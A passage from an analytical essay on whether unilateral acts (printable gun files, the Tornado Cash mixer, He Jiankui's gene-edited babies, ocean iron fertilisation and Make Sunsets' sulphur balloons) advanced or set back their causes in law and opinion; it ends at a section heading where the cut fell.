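None of these governments has proposed to ban encryption outright. In December 2024, after Chinese hackers broke into American telephone networks, US cybersecurity officials advised people to use encrypted messaging.

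### Printable guns and a cryptocurrency mixer

If publishing code were enough to change the law, later releases that spread just as irreversibly should have changed it too. In May 2013 Defense Distributed, a Texan company founded by the gun-rights activist Cody Wilson, posted files for 3D-printing a plastic pistol. People downloaded them more than 100,000 times in two days. The State Department then used the same export rules that had threatened Zimmermann to order the company to take the files down, but copies were already on file-sharing sites.

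Wilson's company sued in 2015, arguing, as Bernstein had, that computer files are speech. A court denied it a preliminary injunction, and an appeals court upheld the denial in 2016. In 2018 the Trump administration agreed to let the company publish, but a group of states sued, and a federal judge in Seattle blocked the agreement the day before it was due to take effect.

The resulting law is much stricter than the law on encryption. Federal export rules written in 2020 require a licence before anyone posts ready-to-print files for a complete gun, or for its frame or receiver, on the open internet, while the same department requires only an e-mail about encryption code. New Jersey went further in 2018 and made it a crime to distribute such files to most people in the state. Defense Distributed's challenge to that law was before a federal appeals court at the start of 2026. Wilson achieved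 his direct aim, since anyone determined to find the files still can, but he has made little progress on his legal aim and provoked at least one new criminal law.

Tornado Cash is a mixing service, which hides where cryptocurrency came from. Users pay fixed amounts into a shared pool and later withdraw them to a new address. To withdraw, they provide a mathematical proof that they made a deposit, without revealing which one. The service runs as a program on the Ethereum network. In 2020 its developers gave up the power to alter its core, so nobody could switch it off.

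In August 2022 the US Treasury banned Americans from using the cryptocurrency mixer Tornado Cash, saying that criminals had laundered more than $7 billion through it, including $455 million stolen by North Korean hackers. Six users sued, with funding from the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. In November 2024 an appeals court ruled that the Treasury had exceeded its powers. The law allowed the Treasury to block property, and the court held that the program was not property because its developers had irreversibly made it impossible for anyone to own or control. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

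In May 2024 a Dutch court sentenced Alexey Pertsev, a developer of Tornado Cash, to five years and four months in prison for money laundering, and he appealed. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted another of its developers, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, which carries up to five years in prison. The jurors could not agree on two other, more serious charges, so prosecutors could retry him on them. At the start of 2026 Storm had not been sentenced and was asking the judge to overturn the conviction.

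Zimmermann gave PGP away and went back to consulting, whereas the Tornado Cash developers ran a website for their service and stood to profit from its use. Prosecutors could therefore bring charges over a business as well as a publication. The cases also differed in who else wanted the law to change. Microsoft had a lot of money at stake in exporting encryption, and Coinbase had enough at stake in the sanctions to pay for a lawsuit. No large company needed to put printable guns on the internet, and Wilson is still subject to a licensing rule, even though his files, like PGP, have spread too widely to be recalled.

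## Gene-edited babies: does a first case open the way or close it?

An edited embryo does not spread, unlike rabbit viruses and free software, which kept spreading after their owners released them. He Jiankui's disclosure of the first births in November 2018 did not make anyone better able to edit embryos. Anyone repeating the procedure would still need doctors, a clinic and, to do so lawfully, a government's consent. His act could therefore help his cause only as a precedent, by making the second case easier than the first.

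### A pioneer's expectations

He Jiankui's direct aim was to protect the children of HIV-positive fathers from infection. Cohen (2019), in *The untold story of the 'circle of trust'*, reports that he looked for couples who had suffered discrimination because of HIV and wanted to spare their children the same. But he also had much larger plans. In a March 2017 application to a hospital ethics committee, he promised the greatest achievement since IVF, which he noted had earned a Nobel Prize, and "hope to numerous genetic disease patients". The consultant Steve Lombardi, whom he asked to find investors, understood that he planned to prove the method on an HIV-related gene and then edit genes linked to heart disease.

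He Jiankui wanted credit as well. William Hurlbut, a Stanford bioethicist who tried to dissuade him, recalls in Vision's *Genetically Modified Babies* that he was keen to do an important "first". Hurlbut also thought he was idealistic, and says He Jiankui feared that a long debate would delay help for patients.

He Jiankui expected criticism and seems to have expected it to pass. In a video released with the news (described in Goodyear 2023, *The Transformative, Alarming Power of Gene Editing*), he said that families needed the technology and that he was "willing to take the criticism for them". He also recalled the panic over Louise Brown's birth and the decades in which rules and attitudes had adapted to IVF. Hemphill, in *CRISPR Babies*, notes that he kept citing the IVF pioneers.

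Benjamin Hurlbut, William's son and a historian of biomedicine at Arizona State University, has studied where this confidence came from. According to the Genetic Literacy Project's *Ethics and the controversial decision to make gene-edited babies* (2018), father and son had discussed the ethics of genome editing with He Jiankui more than any other Western scholars, and neither supported what he did. In *Decoding the CRISPR-baby stories*, Hurlbut (2021) argues that stories about how science progresses and how heroes are made shaped He Jiankui's plan. For example, a senior American scientist remarked at a small meeting in Berkeley in January 2017 that one or two people drive many major breakthroughs.

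Hurlbut also blames a report that the US national academies published a few weeks later, which said that trials of heritable editing "might be permitted" if they met strict criteria. He Jiankui told the organisers of the Hong Kong summit that he had met every criterion, which astonished at least one of the report's authors. The authors reply that he ignored the criteria, and the evidence supports them. Still, his expectation was less foolish than it now looks, because an eminent committee had already accepted heritable editing in principle.

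He also knew that a first case could block later ones. In July 2017, about a month after the first two couples agreed to join his trial, he ended a talk in New York with a slide about Jesse Gelsinger, a teenager who died in a gene therapy trial in 1999. He warned the audience to go slowly because "a single case of failure may kill the entire field", but did not mention that his own trial was under way.

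### What he edited, and why it proved so little

He Jiankui chose to edit CCR5, the gene for a protein on the surface of immune cells. Most strains of HIV need that protein to enter these cells. A small number of people, mostly of European descent, inherit two copies of the gene with the same 32 letters of DNA missing, and they strongly resist infection. He injected CRISPR into newly fertilised eggs to disable the gene in a similar way.

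Greely writes in *Henry T Greely on He Jiankui's CRISPR babies* that neither twin seems to have the 32-letter deletion. Cells read a gene three letters at a time, so adding or removing a number of letters that is not a multiple of three garbles everything after the edit. In one twin, He Jiankui's data showed four letters missing from one copy and one extra letter in the other, so both copies were probably useless. In the other twin, one copy had lost 15 letters, which removes five building blocks from the protein and leaves the rest intact. Her second copy was unchanged, and He Jiankui acknowledged in Hong Kong that she would not be protected.

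There were also signs of mosaicism, meaning that the editing differed from cell to cell. In *Science or science fiction?*, from the Council for the Advancement of Science Writing, the gene-editing specialist Kiran Musunuru said he was sure the experiment was real, partly because a hoaxer would be unlikely to present such flawed data.

Even perfect editing would have met little medical need. Clinics can wash HIV out of sperm before fertilisation, as this trial did, so the fathers were not going to infect their children. *Getting serious about the challenge of regulating germline gene therapy* records that HIV specialists raised this objection immediately. Craig Mello, a Nobel laureate who advised one of He Jiankui's companies, had already told He in April 2018 that the treatment was feeding the fear and stigma about HIV that the parents wanted their children to escape.

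A third child was born in 2019 to another couple. In January 2026 He Jiankui said that all three children were healthy, but no independent body has assessed them (Mo, 2026, *这项研究刚挂出预印本，科学界就吵了起来*). He has not published his full data either. In 2023 the Center for Genetics and Society complained in *Another profile of the CRISPR-babies guy* that the public knew almost nothing about the children. Their privacy is a good reason for much of this silence, but the silence also means that the experiment has produced very little evidence about safety.

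In November 2018 the geneticist George Church, one of the few scientists to defend any part of the experiment, asked whether it was "a Jesse Gelsinger or a Louise Brown" event (Cohen 2018, *I feel an obligation to be balanced*). It was neither. *Germline genome editing of human IVF embryos*, which argues against overly strict limits, explains why it could never have been a second Louise Brown. A baby born to an infertile woman is an obvious success at birth, while a child who might resist HIV can benefit only later, if at all.

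Even if the edit had worked, its benefit would have been very hard to detect. Suppose an ordinary child in China has a one in a thousand lifetime chance of catching HIV. There would then be a 99.7% chance that three unedited children all stayed free of it, so three uninfected adults would not show that the edit had protected them. Detecting the effect would take thousands of edited children, followed for decades. He Jiankui followed the IVF pioneers in going ahead, but he chose a condition for which a few births could not demonstrate a benefit.

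### Condemnation and desertion

Acceptance in China looked possible for about a day. State media celebrated the news, and Zhu Qingshi, the former university president who had recruited He Jiankui, called the work "very meaningful". Then more than 100 Chinese scientists signed a declaration calling it crazy, and Zhu said that gene editing was not his field. He Jiankui's university said it had known nothing about the work, and the hospital whose committee had supposedly approved the trial said the signatures on the approval looked forged.

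He Jiankui's publicist, Ryan Ferrell, counted about sixty people outside the study who had known or suspected what He was doing. Some had objected strongly, while others had been encouraging or at least polite. Stephen Quake, He's former supervisor at Stanford, had advised against the experiment, but when he heard of the pregnancy he wrote, "Wow, that's quite an achievement!" Hardly any of the sixty defended He in public afterwards. William Hurlbut said that people who had once supported He had thrown him "under the bus".

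These sixty people are also a good test of the unilateralist's curse. Several of them knew more about medicine than He Jiankui did and shared his hope that gene editing would relieve inherited disease. Mello, Quake and the paediatrician Matthew Porteus all advised him against the experiment or condemned it before it became public. Bill Efcavitch, an executive who advised He's company, thought the world was much more likely to demonise him than to lionise him. Someone in He's position should have weighed their judgements heavily as evidence, and they were right about the reaction.

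On 29 November 2018, within a week of the news, the summit's organising committee called the experiment irresponsible. It did not call for a ban, and said it was time to define a responsible path towards such trials. MIT Technology Review found it striking that, despite the anger, the summit's leaders neither sought a moratorium nor concluded that humanity was unfit to engineer its own heredity.

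By January 2019 He Jiankui had written to William Hurlbut, "I recognize I pushed too quickly", adding that he should first have had an open dialogue with regulators, scientists and the public. That December a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan for practising medicine illegally. It also convicted two colleagues. He left prison in April 2022.

### What was already forbidden

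Many of the current barriers to gene-edited babies existed before He Jiankui announced his work. By then, about 30 countries besides China had directly or indirectly outlawed the practice, according to Scientific American's *CRISPR-Edited Babies Arrived, and Regulators Are Still Racing to Catch Up* (October 2019). In the United States, a rider that Congress first attached to a spending bill in December 2015 stops the Food and Drug Administration from considering any trial that would start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. Scientists also had a norm against clinical use, which the first international summit on human gene editing, held the same month, declared irresponsible until the safety questions were settled and there was "broad societal consensus" (quoted in *Lessons Learned From Failures and Success Stories of HIV Breakthroughs*).

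China also had a prohibition, but it carried no specific penalties. Most of the new law is Chinese. Scientific American reports that the government tightened its regulations in March 2019, with fines of up to $15,000 and five-year research bans. A criminal law amendment that took effect in March 2021 made it a crime to implant an edited embryo, with up to seven years in prison in the worst cases. Guidelines issued in 2024 again barred researchers from attempting it.

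| Place | Position in November 2018 | Change since then |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Rider blocks clinical trials; no federal money for embryo editing | Congress has kept renewing the rider |
| China | Prohibited, without specific penalties | Fines and research bans in 2019; a crime since 2021 |
| United Kingdom, Canada | Prohibited by law | No relaxation |
| International scientific bodies | Irresponsible until safe and widely accepted | Same position in more detail; some calls for a fixed halt |

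He Jiankui therefore did not cause the American ban, though critics sometimes treat it as his legacy. But he may have helped it survive. In May 2019 a House subcommittee left the rider out of a draft bill, partly because it also blocks mitochondrial donation, which some members wanted to allow. The full committee restored it within weeks. Six months after news of the twins, few politicians are likely to have wanted to explain a vote that appeared to permit gene-edited babies. This is the clearest case in which his act may have kept a ban in place in another country.

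The international response was slower and milder. In March 2019, scientists and ethicists from seven countries proposed in *Nature* that nations voluntarily forbid clinical use for perhaps five years. They wanted any country that later allowed it to first give public notice and establish that its society broadly agreed. The National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, supported the proposal. In April, 62 scientists and industry representatives asked the US government to lead a binding moratorium and got no answer. No government agreed to a moratorium. Jennifer Doudna, one of CRISPR's inventors, opposed one because she thought the word would stifle discussion.

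In September 2020, a commission of the American national academies and Britain's Royal Society said that nobody should attempt a pregnancy with an edited embryo until researchers could reliably make precise changes without unwanted ones. It also described how a country might allow first uses, beginning with serious single-gene diseases and couples who had little or no other chance of an unaffected child of their own. In July 2021, the World Health Organization recommended, among other measures, an international register of studies and a confidential way to report suspected illegal work. The reporting system was a sensible response, because sixty people had had some inkling of the first case and none of them had raised the alarm.

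Admirers of unilateral action hope it will force authorities to make a decision, and to some extent the births did. The answer was "not yet", with conditions for going ahead later. But the academies had listed similar criteria in 2017, before the births, so the births did more to make the conditions stricter than to make authorities consider the question.

The organisers of the third summit, in London in March 2023, took the same position, saying that nobody had yet shown the technique to be safe and that the public debate was unfinished. *Looking Back into the Future* (2023), a University of Kent report on an online meeting that invited He Jiankui to speak, explained that political sensitivity had until then prevented any open discussion with him in China. He Jiankui had said in 2018 that society would decide what to do next, but his criminal conviction made that question harder to discuss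 in China.

On 27 May 2025 three bodies that represent researchers and companies in gene and cell therapy called for a ten-year global moratorium on embryo editing. Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025) also recommends stronger legal bans, no academic or financial rewards for unsanctioned work, and limits on access to equipment. The statement mentions the 2018 births but focuses on the risk that premature use could damage the credibility of genetic medicine as a whole. The organisations' members sell or develop treatments that edit the cells of existing patients, so they have a commercial interest in distancing themselves from embryo editing, though their worry may still be reasonable. The statement shows that more than six years after the births, the most established people in gene editing still regarded embryo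 editing as a liability.

### Opinion and research before and after

The available polls do not show that public support for embryo editing rose or fell after the announcement. *Disease Resistance and the Definition of Genetic Enhancement*, which reviewed surveys from before the case, found no clear trend. Many respondents, though not a majority, accepted editing to prevent inherited disease, and far fewer accepted it for enhancement. An Associated Press–NORC poll of about 1,000 American adults in mid-December 2018, about three weeks after the news, used a question similar to one Pew had asked before the announcement. About seven in ten favoured editing to prevent a fatal inherited disease, much as in Pew's survey, and only about one in eight favoured editing for intelligence.

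These are different samples and differently worded questions, so the comparison can't detect a small change, but it does make a collapse unlikely, at least in the United States. A study that asked the same people the same questions before and after would settle the matter, but nobody appears to have run one.

In a larger Pew survey of 20 countries, published in 2020, majorities in every country approved of editing a baby's genes to treat a serious disease the baby would have at birth. Yet majorities in 16 of those countries called scientific research on gene editing a misuse of technology, according to Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance*. Many people evidently want the treatment but object to the research it requires. The psychologist Sam Riedijk, who runs public dialogues on the subject in the Netherlands, told Undark that small changes in a question can sway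 the answers. Her group's review of a decade of such studies found that participants tended to be highly educated and mostly white.

*Governance of Heritable Human Gene Editing World-Wide and Beyond* describes a clearer change, from "unconditional acceptance" of gene editing to doubt. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier surveys, which never found unconditional acceptance. The paper is more convincing on people's resentment at hearing about such decisions after scientists have made them, and He Jiankui's case is a clear example. According to ASU News' *Shocking announcement of world’s 1st gene-edited babies ushers in brave new world* (2018), he had wanted to survey Chinese attitudes to genome editing and had discussed the surveys with the Hurlbuts, so he knew that public opinion mattered.

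There is no count of embryo-editing experiments before and after 2018, so it is unclear how far research slowed. Chinese scientists told Cohen in 2019 that the scandal had affected their work. Scholarly attention to the ethics and regulation of human genome editing rose sharply, though this measures concern about the technique rather than progress with it. *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* found fewer than 10 Chinese articles on these subjects in 2015, 205 in 2019, and more than 150 in 2023.

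Laboratory work continued elsewhere. In 2020 Dieter Egli's team at Columbia University reported using CRISPR on embryos that carried a mutation causing blindness. About half failed to repair the cut properly, and some lost large stretches of DNA or an entire chromosome. This result probably did more than any ethical statement to persuade specialists that the method was unfit for patients, and it would have done so without He Jiankui's experiment.

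In June 2026 Egli's team reported much better results with base editing, which changes single letters of DNA without cutting through both strands. According to Mo, the researchers treated fertilised eggs and two-cell embryos, altering one gene that affects cholesterol and another involved in making fetal haemoglobin. They found none of the widespread damage that CRISPR had caused, and in some embryos they changed both genes at once. But some embryos were still mosaics, and Egli warned that the method was not ready for the clinic. In 2018 Shoukhrat Mitalipov feared that new limits would set the field back for decades, but this has not happened in laboratory research.

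Alexis Komor, who helped develop base editing, was alarmed by the embryo-editing study and thought it might have broken a "gentleman's agreement" among researchers (Tangermann, 2026, *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"*). If so, the agreement had held for several years after the twins were born, which would suggest that their birth had not made embryo editing respectable.

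### The new companies

Businesses now want to produce the next gene-edited babies, which is the best evidence that a first case opened the way. Preventive, an American company that says it is testing whether embryo editing can be safe, has raised roughly $30 million from investors including Brian Armstrong, the head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. Manhattan Genomics, which planned to prevent diseases such as cystic fibrosis, closed in March 2026 because of a conflict between its founders. One of them, Cathy Tie, then started Origin Genomics. Another company, Bootstrap Bio, made intelligence a large part of its pitch.

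Little of this seems to result from He Jiankui's experiment. Aleksei Mikhalchenko, who spent years editing embryos in Oregon, told Undark that he had seen no sign of anyone pushing the work towards the clinic until several companies appeared in 2025. If the 2018 births had shown investors an opening, they would probably have acted sooner than six or seven years later. More recent developments explain the timing better. Researchers had improved base editing, regulators had approved a CRISPR treatment for sickle cell disease in 2023, and doctors had treated a baby with an editing drug made for him alone.

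The success of these treatments may increase demand for heritable editing. KSL's *Gene-edited babies are now closer to becoming a reality* notes that patients can still pass the mutation to their children after treatment repairs their own cells.

The companies mostly present themselves as different from He Jiankui. Preventive speaks of working "safely and responsibly", and Origin has promised to operate only in the United States, under independent ethical oversight and within the law. Both emphasise serious genetic disease, whereas he targeted an infection that parents could already avoid passing on. Any founder who wants a licence has to explain how their work would differ from his experiment, which set a low standard.

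The separation is incomplete. Tie was publicly He Jiankui's partner in 2025, and MIT Technology Review headlined a profile of her "Bride of 'China's Frankenstein'". A personal connection does not show that she borrowed his method, and her company's declared approach is nearly the opposite of his. She made her case in a scientific journal in September 2026, and *Making gene-edited babies is illegal* (Stein, 2026) describes Origin's aim as proving that the benefits outweigh the risks, an argument He Jiankui skipped.

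Others also seem to be looking for ways around regulation, as He Jiankui did. Bootstrap's co-founder has talked about testing gene editing on adults in Próspera, a lightly regulated zone in Honduras, and the Wall Street Journal reported that Preventive had considered working in the United Arab Emirates. At a meeting in Berkeley in June 2025, the biologist Max Berry suggested implanting edited embryos abroad and thought it could be done within two years with enough money. He Jiankui had considered Thailand for the same reason in 2017. Berry also argued that the technique's only real use was enhancement, a use He Jiankui had publicly rejected.

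Berry's reasoning gives reason to doubt that users will defend embryo editing as they defended IVF. Most couples at risk of passing on a disease can have their embryos tested and choose a healthy one. Editing would be necessary only if every embryo were affected. A 2019 analysis of 19 single-gene disorders, cited by Undark, estimated fewer than a dozen such births a year in the United States. The numbers are larger elsewhere. In sub-Saharan Africa, perhaps thousands of couples are in this position because of sickle cell disease, but they have little influence over regulators in Washington or Beijing.

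### Nearer or further than it would have been

If He Jiankui had not edited babies' genes, somebody else might have tried. Doudna thinks edited babies became inevitable in 2015, when a Chinese team first used CRISPR on human embryos, and Lombardi thought much the same. Money was also available in 2018. Lombardi had found several investors willing to hear a pitch, and the New York fertility doctor John Zhang was discussing a joint clinic in China with He Jiankui.

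The scandal ended those plans. Zhang told Cohen that "of course" there would be no further collaboration. The first case inspired an imitator, the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov, who announced in June 2019 that he wanted to make more HIV-resistant babies. Within months, after a public rebuke from the World Health Organization, he said he would wait for permission from Russia's health ministry. As far as anyone knows, no more edited children have been born.

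For most of the time since 2018, embryo editing was not good enough to license, so not all of those years were lost to backlash. The Columbia results of 2020 suggest that any early clinic would have harmed embryos and possibly children, and a well-run regulator would have stopped it. Backlash delays lawful use only once the science would permit it, and that point may still be some way off. Paula Amato, a fertility specialist who has since become an adviser to Preventive, estimated in June 2025 that the technology would be ready in three to five years. The three societies that want a moratorium think the research will take much more than a decade.

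If Amato is right, the harm done by the backlash will soon be visible. The American rider is still in force, Chinese doctors risk prison, and the Broad Institute, which licenses base editing, forbids its licensees to use it for heritable changes. Attitudes among specialists may be softening. *Reversible Germline Editing Framework Challenges Traditional Ethical* (2026) reports that the bioethicists Peter Sykora and Arthur Caplan now think the possibility of reversing an edit undermines the long-standing prohibition. Their argument relies on a new technical development and does not depend on the births of 2018.

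Clinical use is probably somewhat further off than it would have been without He Jiankui's experiment, though poor technology accounts for most of the wait so far. He partly achieved his direct aim, in one twin, against a risk that was already small. He lost ground on his legal aim, especially in China. He became a pioneer, but Hurlbut observed that nearly every news story about Doudna and Emmanuelle Charpentier's 2020 Nobel Prize for CRISPR also mentioned him as the villain.

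## Ocean fertilisation and sulphur balloons: does one actor's backlash reach the whole field?

After He Jiankui's announcement, governments could leave laboratory embryo research alone because it stopped well short of a pregnancy. Climate researchers are more vulnerable to a backlash because a careful experiment can be physically almost identical to a stunt. Studying how iron feeds plankton in the open ocean requires putting iron in the sea, and studying how sulphate particles behave in the stratosphere may require releasing a few there. A rule written to prevent stunts may therefore stop legitimate experiments too.

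### Planktos and a backlash against a plan

In roughly a third of the ocean, microscopic plants have enough of most nutrients but too little iron. Adding iron makes them multiply, and they take up carbon dioxide as they grow. Animals and bacteria then eat most of them near the surface, which releases the carbon. The method keeps carbon out of the air for centuries only if a substantial share of the dead plants sinks into deep water.

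In 2007 Planktos, a Californian company headed by Russ George, announced that it would spread up to 100 tonnes of iron over 10,000 square kilometres of the Pacific west of the Galápagos Islands. It hoped to sell carbon credits for the resulting plankton bloom. Scientists had used a few tonnes at most in experiments. When American officials told Planktos that it might need a permit under ocean-dumping law, the company said it would use a ship not flying the American flag.

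That June, scientific advisers to the London Convention and Protocol, the treaties on dumping waste at sea, issued a statement of concern about large-scale fertilisation. The member countries endorsed it in November. Planktos gave up in February 2008 for lack of money, and blamed a "highly effective disinformation campaign" by opponents of carbon offsets.

Governments kept making rules after the company had failed. In May 2008 the countries in the UN Convention on Biological Diversity asked one another to prevent ocean fertilisation, except for small scientific studies in coastal waters. Oceanographers advising UNESCO called the coastal limit arbitrary and counterproductive, because the waters that lack iron are mostly far from land. In October the London treaty countries agreed on a more workable exception for "legitimate scientific research", and in 2010 they adopted a procedure for deciding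 what qualified. That same year, the countries in the biodiversity convention extended their call for restraint to all climate-related geoengineering.

Planktos never carried out its plan, so these decisions were a reaction to an announcement. Other companies had similar ideas, including an Australian firm that wanted to fertilise the sea near the Philippines with urea, and the treaty countries would probably have taken up the subject eventually. But the 2007 statement came within weeks of George's announcement, and Planktos was mostly responsible for its timing.

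The backlash almost immediately affected careful researchers who had nothing to do with Planktos. In January 2009 a German and Indian team was sailing to the Southern Ocean to fertilise about 300 square kilometres when campaigners complained that the experiment, called LOHAFEX, broke the new biodiversity decision. The German government suspended it, commissioned independent reviews, and let it go ahead about two weeks later.

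### Iron for salmon

For his second attempt, George used the village of Old Massett's wish to restore its salmon. The village put about C$2.5 million into the 2012 project, and a chartered fishing boat released the iron more than 300 kilometres west of Haida Gwaii. The news came out that October, while members of the biodiversity convention were meeting in India. Guujaaw, then president of the Council of the Haida Nation, said the villagers had voted for what they understood to be a salmon project. He believed they would not have agreed if they had known of possible harm or of a conflict with an international convention.

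After the project put iron into the water, satellites recorded an unusually large bloom, so it plausibly achieved the first part of its direct aim. The biologists Sonia Batten and James Gower later compared the satellite record with plankton samples collected by commercial ships. They found that 2012 was an unusual year in the area but could not firmly attribute the changes in animal plankton to the iron.

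The effect on salmon is even less certain. Supporters point to 2013, when Alaskan fishers caught about 220 million pink salmon, a record at the time. Those fish had gone to sea in 2012, so the dates fit. But salmon runs vary severalfold from year to year, nobody showed that most of these fish had fed in the bloom, and many came from hatcheries. Sockeye salmon in the Fraser River, which return mainly after four years, make a useful comparison. About 20 million came back in 2014, after the iron, compared with about 28 million in 2010, before it. (Some researchers attribute the 2010 run to iron in ash from an Alaskan volcano, which is partly where the idea for the project came from. Others dispute this.)

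The project produced even less evidence about carbon. Measuring how much carbon sinks requires instruments deep below the bloom and a comparison with untreated water nearby, and no published measurement shows that the iron added in 2012 locked any carbon away. The company is not known to have sold any carbon credits. It parted with George in 2013. Canadian environment officers searched its office that year but are not known to have brought charges.

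In 2012, treaty countries expressed "grave concern" about the release. A year later they adopted an amendment to the London Protocol that would make their earlier decisions on fertilisation legally binding. Negotiators had been discussing binding rules since 2008, so the Haida project probably sped the amendment up rather than causing it. Two-thirds of the protocol's members must accept the amendment before it takes effect, and by 2025 only a handful had done so.

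The clearest spillover from Haida Gwaii came in Chile. *Nature* reported in 2017 that Oceaneos, a Canadian foundation, was seeking permits to release up to 10 tonnes of iron off the Chilean coast to help fisheries. The Haida project had not asked for permission, and some of those involved in Oceaneos's plan had worked on it. Chilean marine scientists objected, partly because of that history, and the release did not go ahead as planned.

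### Why iron research stopped

Scientists carried out thirteen iron releases in the open ocean between 1993 and 2009, and then none for many years. Twelve of the thirteen had taken place by the end of 2004, more than two years before Planktos announced its plan, so George did not start the slowdown.

The results were a large part of the reason. Iron reliably produced blooms, but only one experiment, in the Southern Ocean in 2004, found that much of the carbon had sunk very deep. LOHAFEX produced a modest bloom that small animals largely ate, and little carbon sank. Funders therefore had scientific grounds for losing interest. The controversy gave them another reason and must have discouraged anyone unsure whether a voyage was worth the trouble, but nobody has separated its effect from that of the results.

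Interest in ocean fertilisation has since returned. In December 2021 the US national academies recommended a research programme, including field trials, estimated to cost $290 million. In 2024 Exploring Ocean Iron Solutions, a group of scientists led from the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution, proposed trials over up to 10,000 square kilometres of the north-east Pacific, starting as early as 2026. The maximum area is the same size as the one Planktos had planned to fertilise, and the location is in the same part of the ocean as the Haida project.

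The group would need money and a permit. By July 2025, the US Environmental Protection Agency had issued only one ocean-dumping permit for research on removing carbon dioxide at sea, according to its web page *Government Action*. That permit was for a trial that made seawater more alkaline, not one that used iron. Iron research in 2026 still appears to depend mainly on models and the thirteen old experiments.

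George therefore made the rules stricter and hurt the reputation of later projects, but he probably caused only part of the delay. The rules still permit research that passes a review, so they are not purely a loss to the field. George did badly by his own standards. He produced a bloom, but no proven increase in salmon and no carbon market, and treaties now restrict the business he wanted to start.

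### A ban that Mexico announced but did not write

Luke Iseman's two balloons carried under 10 grams of sulphur dioxide. He did not track them and told Reuters he did not know what had happened to them, according to a 2023 report carried by The Jakarta Post. They may never have reached the stratosphere, so the first launches may not have achieved even their direct aim.

Mexico reacted on 13 January 2023, about three weeks after the launches became widely known. In *La experimentación con geoingeniería solar no será permitida en México* (2023), the national science council, Conacyt, complained that the company had not notified the government or nearby communities or obtained their consent. The council promised a strategy to prohibit solar geoengineering experiments and cited the 2010 biodiversity decision that had followed the dispute over iron fertilisation.

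Much of the anger was about the choice of Mexico. In the report carried by The Jakarta Post, Agustín Avila, a senior environment official, asked why an American company had brought its experiments there instead of doing them at home. Iseman answered that particles released near the tropics stay up longer, and that he already had a truck and camper in Baja.

Mexico had only announced that it would ban solar geoengineering, the deliberate reflection of sunlight to cool the Earth, but news reports soon described the ban as already in place. Avila acknowledged in a set of slides, *Geoingenieria Climatica*, that the biodiversity convention was not directly linked to geoengineering and that Mexico would need a national agreement on stratospheric aerosols. In March 2023 the ministry told Reuters that it was drafting an official standard but had set no date. More than three years later, EPA's *Frequent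 Questions*, a page last updated in August 2026, still stated that Mexico had not finalised any new regulations. That same month, the Mexican government proposed replacing its 1988 environmental law, according to La República's *Sheinbaum presenta ley ambiental para proteger ecosistemas y enfrentar cambio climático* (2026). Mexico could use the new law to introduce a ban, but the law's announced aims were to restore ecosystems and strengthen environmental justice.

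Even an unwritten ban can deter people, because no university or funder is likely to propose a release in a country whose government has publicly said it will stop one. The statement's wording adds to the deterrent. Its title rules out all "experimentation", while its text commits the government to stopping "large-scale" practices, so a scientist planning to release a kilogram could not tell which applied. The practical loss so far is probably small, since no research team is known to have been preparing a release in Mexico.

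Mexico also wanted other countries to join it, and Avila said in 2023 that it would look for common ground at that year's UN climate summit. In early 2024 Switzerland proposed at the UN Environment Assembly that a group of experts examine the technology's risks and benefits, but governments could not agree on the proposal.

### American regulators and a company with thirteen months of cash

Make Sunsets moved its launches to the United States, where it met weaker resistance. In February 2023 it said it had made three flights near Reno, Nevada. Iseman had asked the aviation authorities for clearance without mentioning the sulphur dioxide. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) said the company had not reported the flights, although a 1972 law on weather modification requires such reports. The law allows fines of up to $10,000 for failing to report, but it does not let NOAA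 refuse permission for flights.

On 15 April 2025 the EPA demanded information from Make Sunsets and gave it 30 days to reply, according to SRM360's *US Environmental Protection Agency Shines Spotlight on "Make Sunsets"*. EPA head Lee Zeldin accused the company of "polluting the air we breathe". Inside Climate News' *As EPA Rolls Back Regulations for Large Industrial Polluters* notes that he had announced 31 actions to loosen environmental rules a month earlier. Two former EPA lawyers helped the company answer, according to Green Prophet's *Make America cool again, says Make Sunsets*.

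The company's releases totalled about 0.1 tons by May 2025. EPA called this amount extraordinarily low, but began reviewing whether it had any power to stop the launches or would need a new law from Congress. EPA's August 2026 page mentions no order against the company. Poulin's *Solar Radiation Modification (SRM) Primer* records launches as late as February 2026.

The company has also survived financially. In its newsletter, Make Sunsets (2022) reported $658,849 in the bank, enough for 16 months, and said that the first wave of publicity had brought 17,000 visits to its website but only 14 small orders. Four years later it had 13 months of cash left, according to Kloosterman (2026), in *What happened to Make Sunsets?*

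None of this has measurably cooled the planet. EPA estimates that the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo put about 20 million tons of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere and cooled the Earth by about 0.3°C. In proportion, 0.1 tons would cool it by less than two billionths of a degree. The company uses a more favourable formula, in which one gram of sulphur dioxide offsets the warming from a ton of carbon dioxide for a year. By that formula, everything it had released by May 2025 offset, for one year, the warming from about a minute and a half of the world's fossil-fuel emissions. Because carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries after the sulphur has gone, a customer would need to buy a new credit every year. At the original price of $10 a credit, offsetting a single ton for a hundred years would cost $1,000.

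### How the press described the launches

Matt Watson, a scientist at the University of Bristol, said that stunts like this make life harder for people trying to do "cautious, ethically grounded work". Carabajal, Santi and colleagues, in *No Governance Is Governance*, looked for signs of this in the press. They searched the LexisNexis news database for "Make Sunsets" from January 2022 to December 2024, analysed 89 articles in English and Spanish, and sorted the risks mentioned into nine types. Unintended effects on the planet made up 29% of the mentions, a lack of rules 16%, poor scientific validation 14% and harm to health about 1%.

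Most of the coverage did not distinguish research from releases that had no research purpose, according to *Solar geoengineering stunt in Mexico prompts calls for governance discussions*, a summary by the Degrees Initiative, the charity that funded the study. Journalists called both "experiments". The researchers think this damages legitimate science, because readers and officials who object to one may come to reject both. Mexico's announcement is their main example.

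The confusion is plausible, but the study is weaker evidence of damage. Its percentages describe types of risk, so they do not show how many articles confused research with deployment. A search for the company's name finds only articles that mention the company, so it cannot show whether the launches changed how journalists write about university research. That would require comparing coverage of that research before and after the launches. The study did not measure readers' opinions. It also dates the Mexican launches to April 2023, a year late and three months after the government reacted to them. The charity behind the study funds research on solar geoengineering, so it has an interest in the distinction between research and deployment.

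### State bans and aircraft trails

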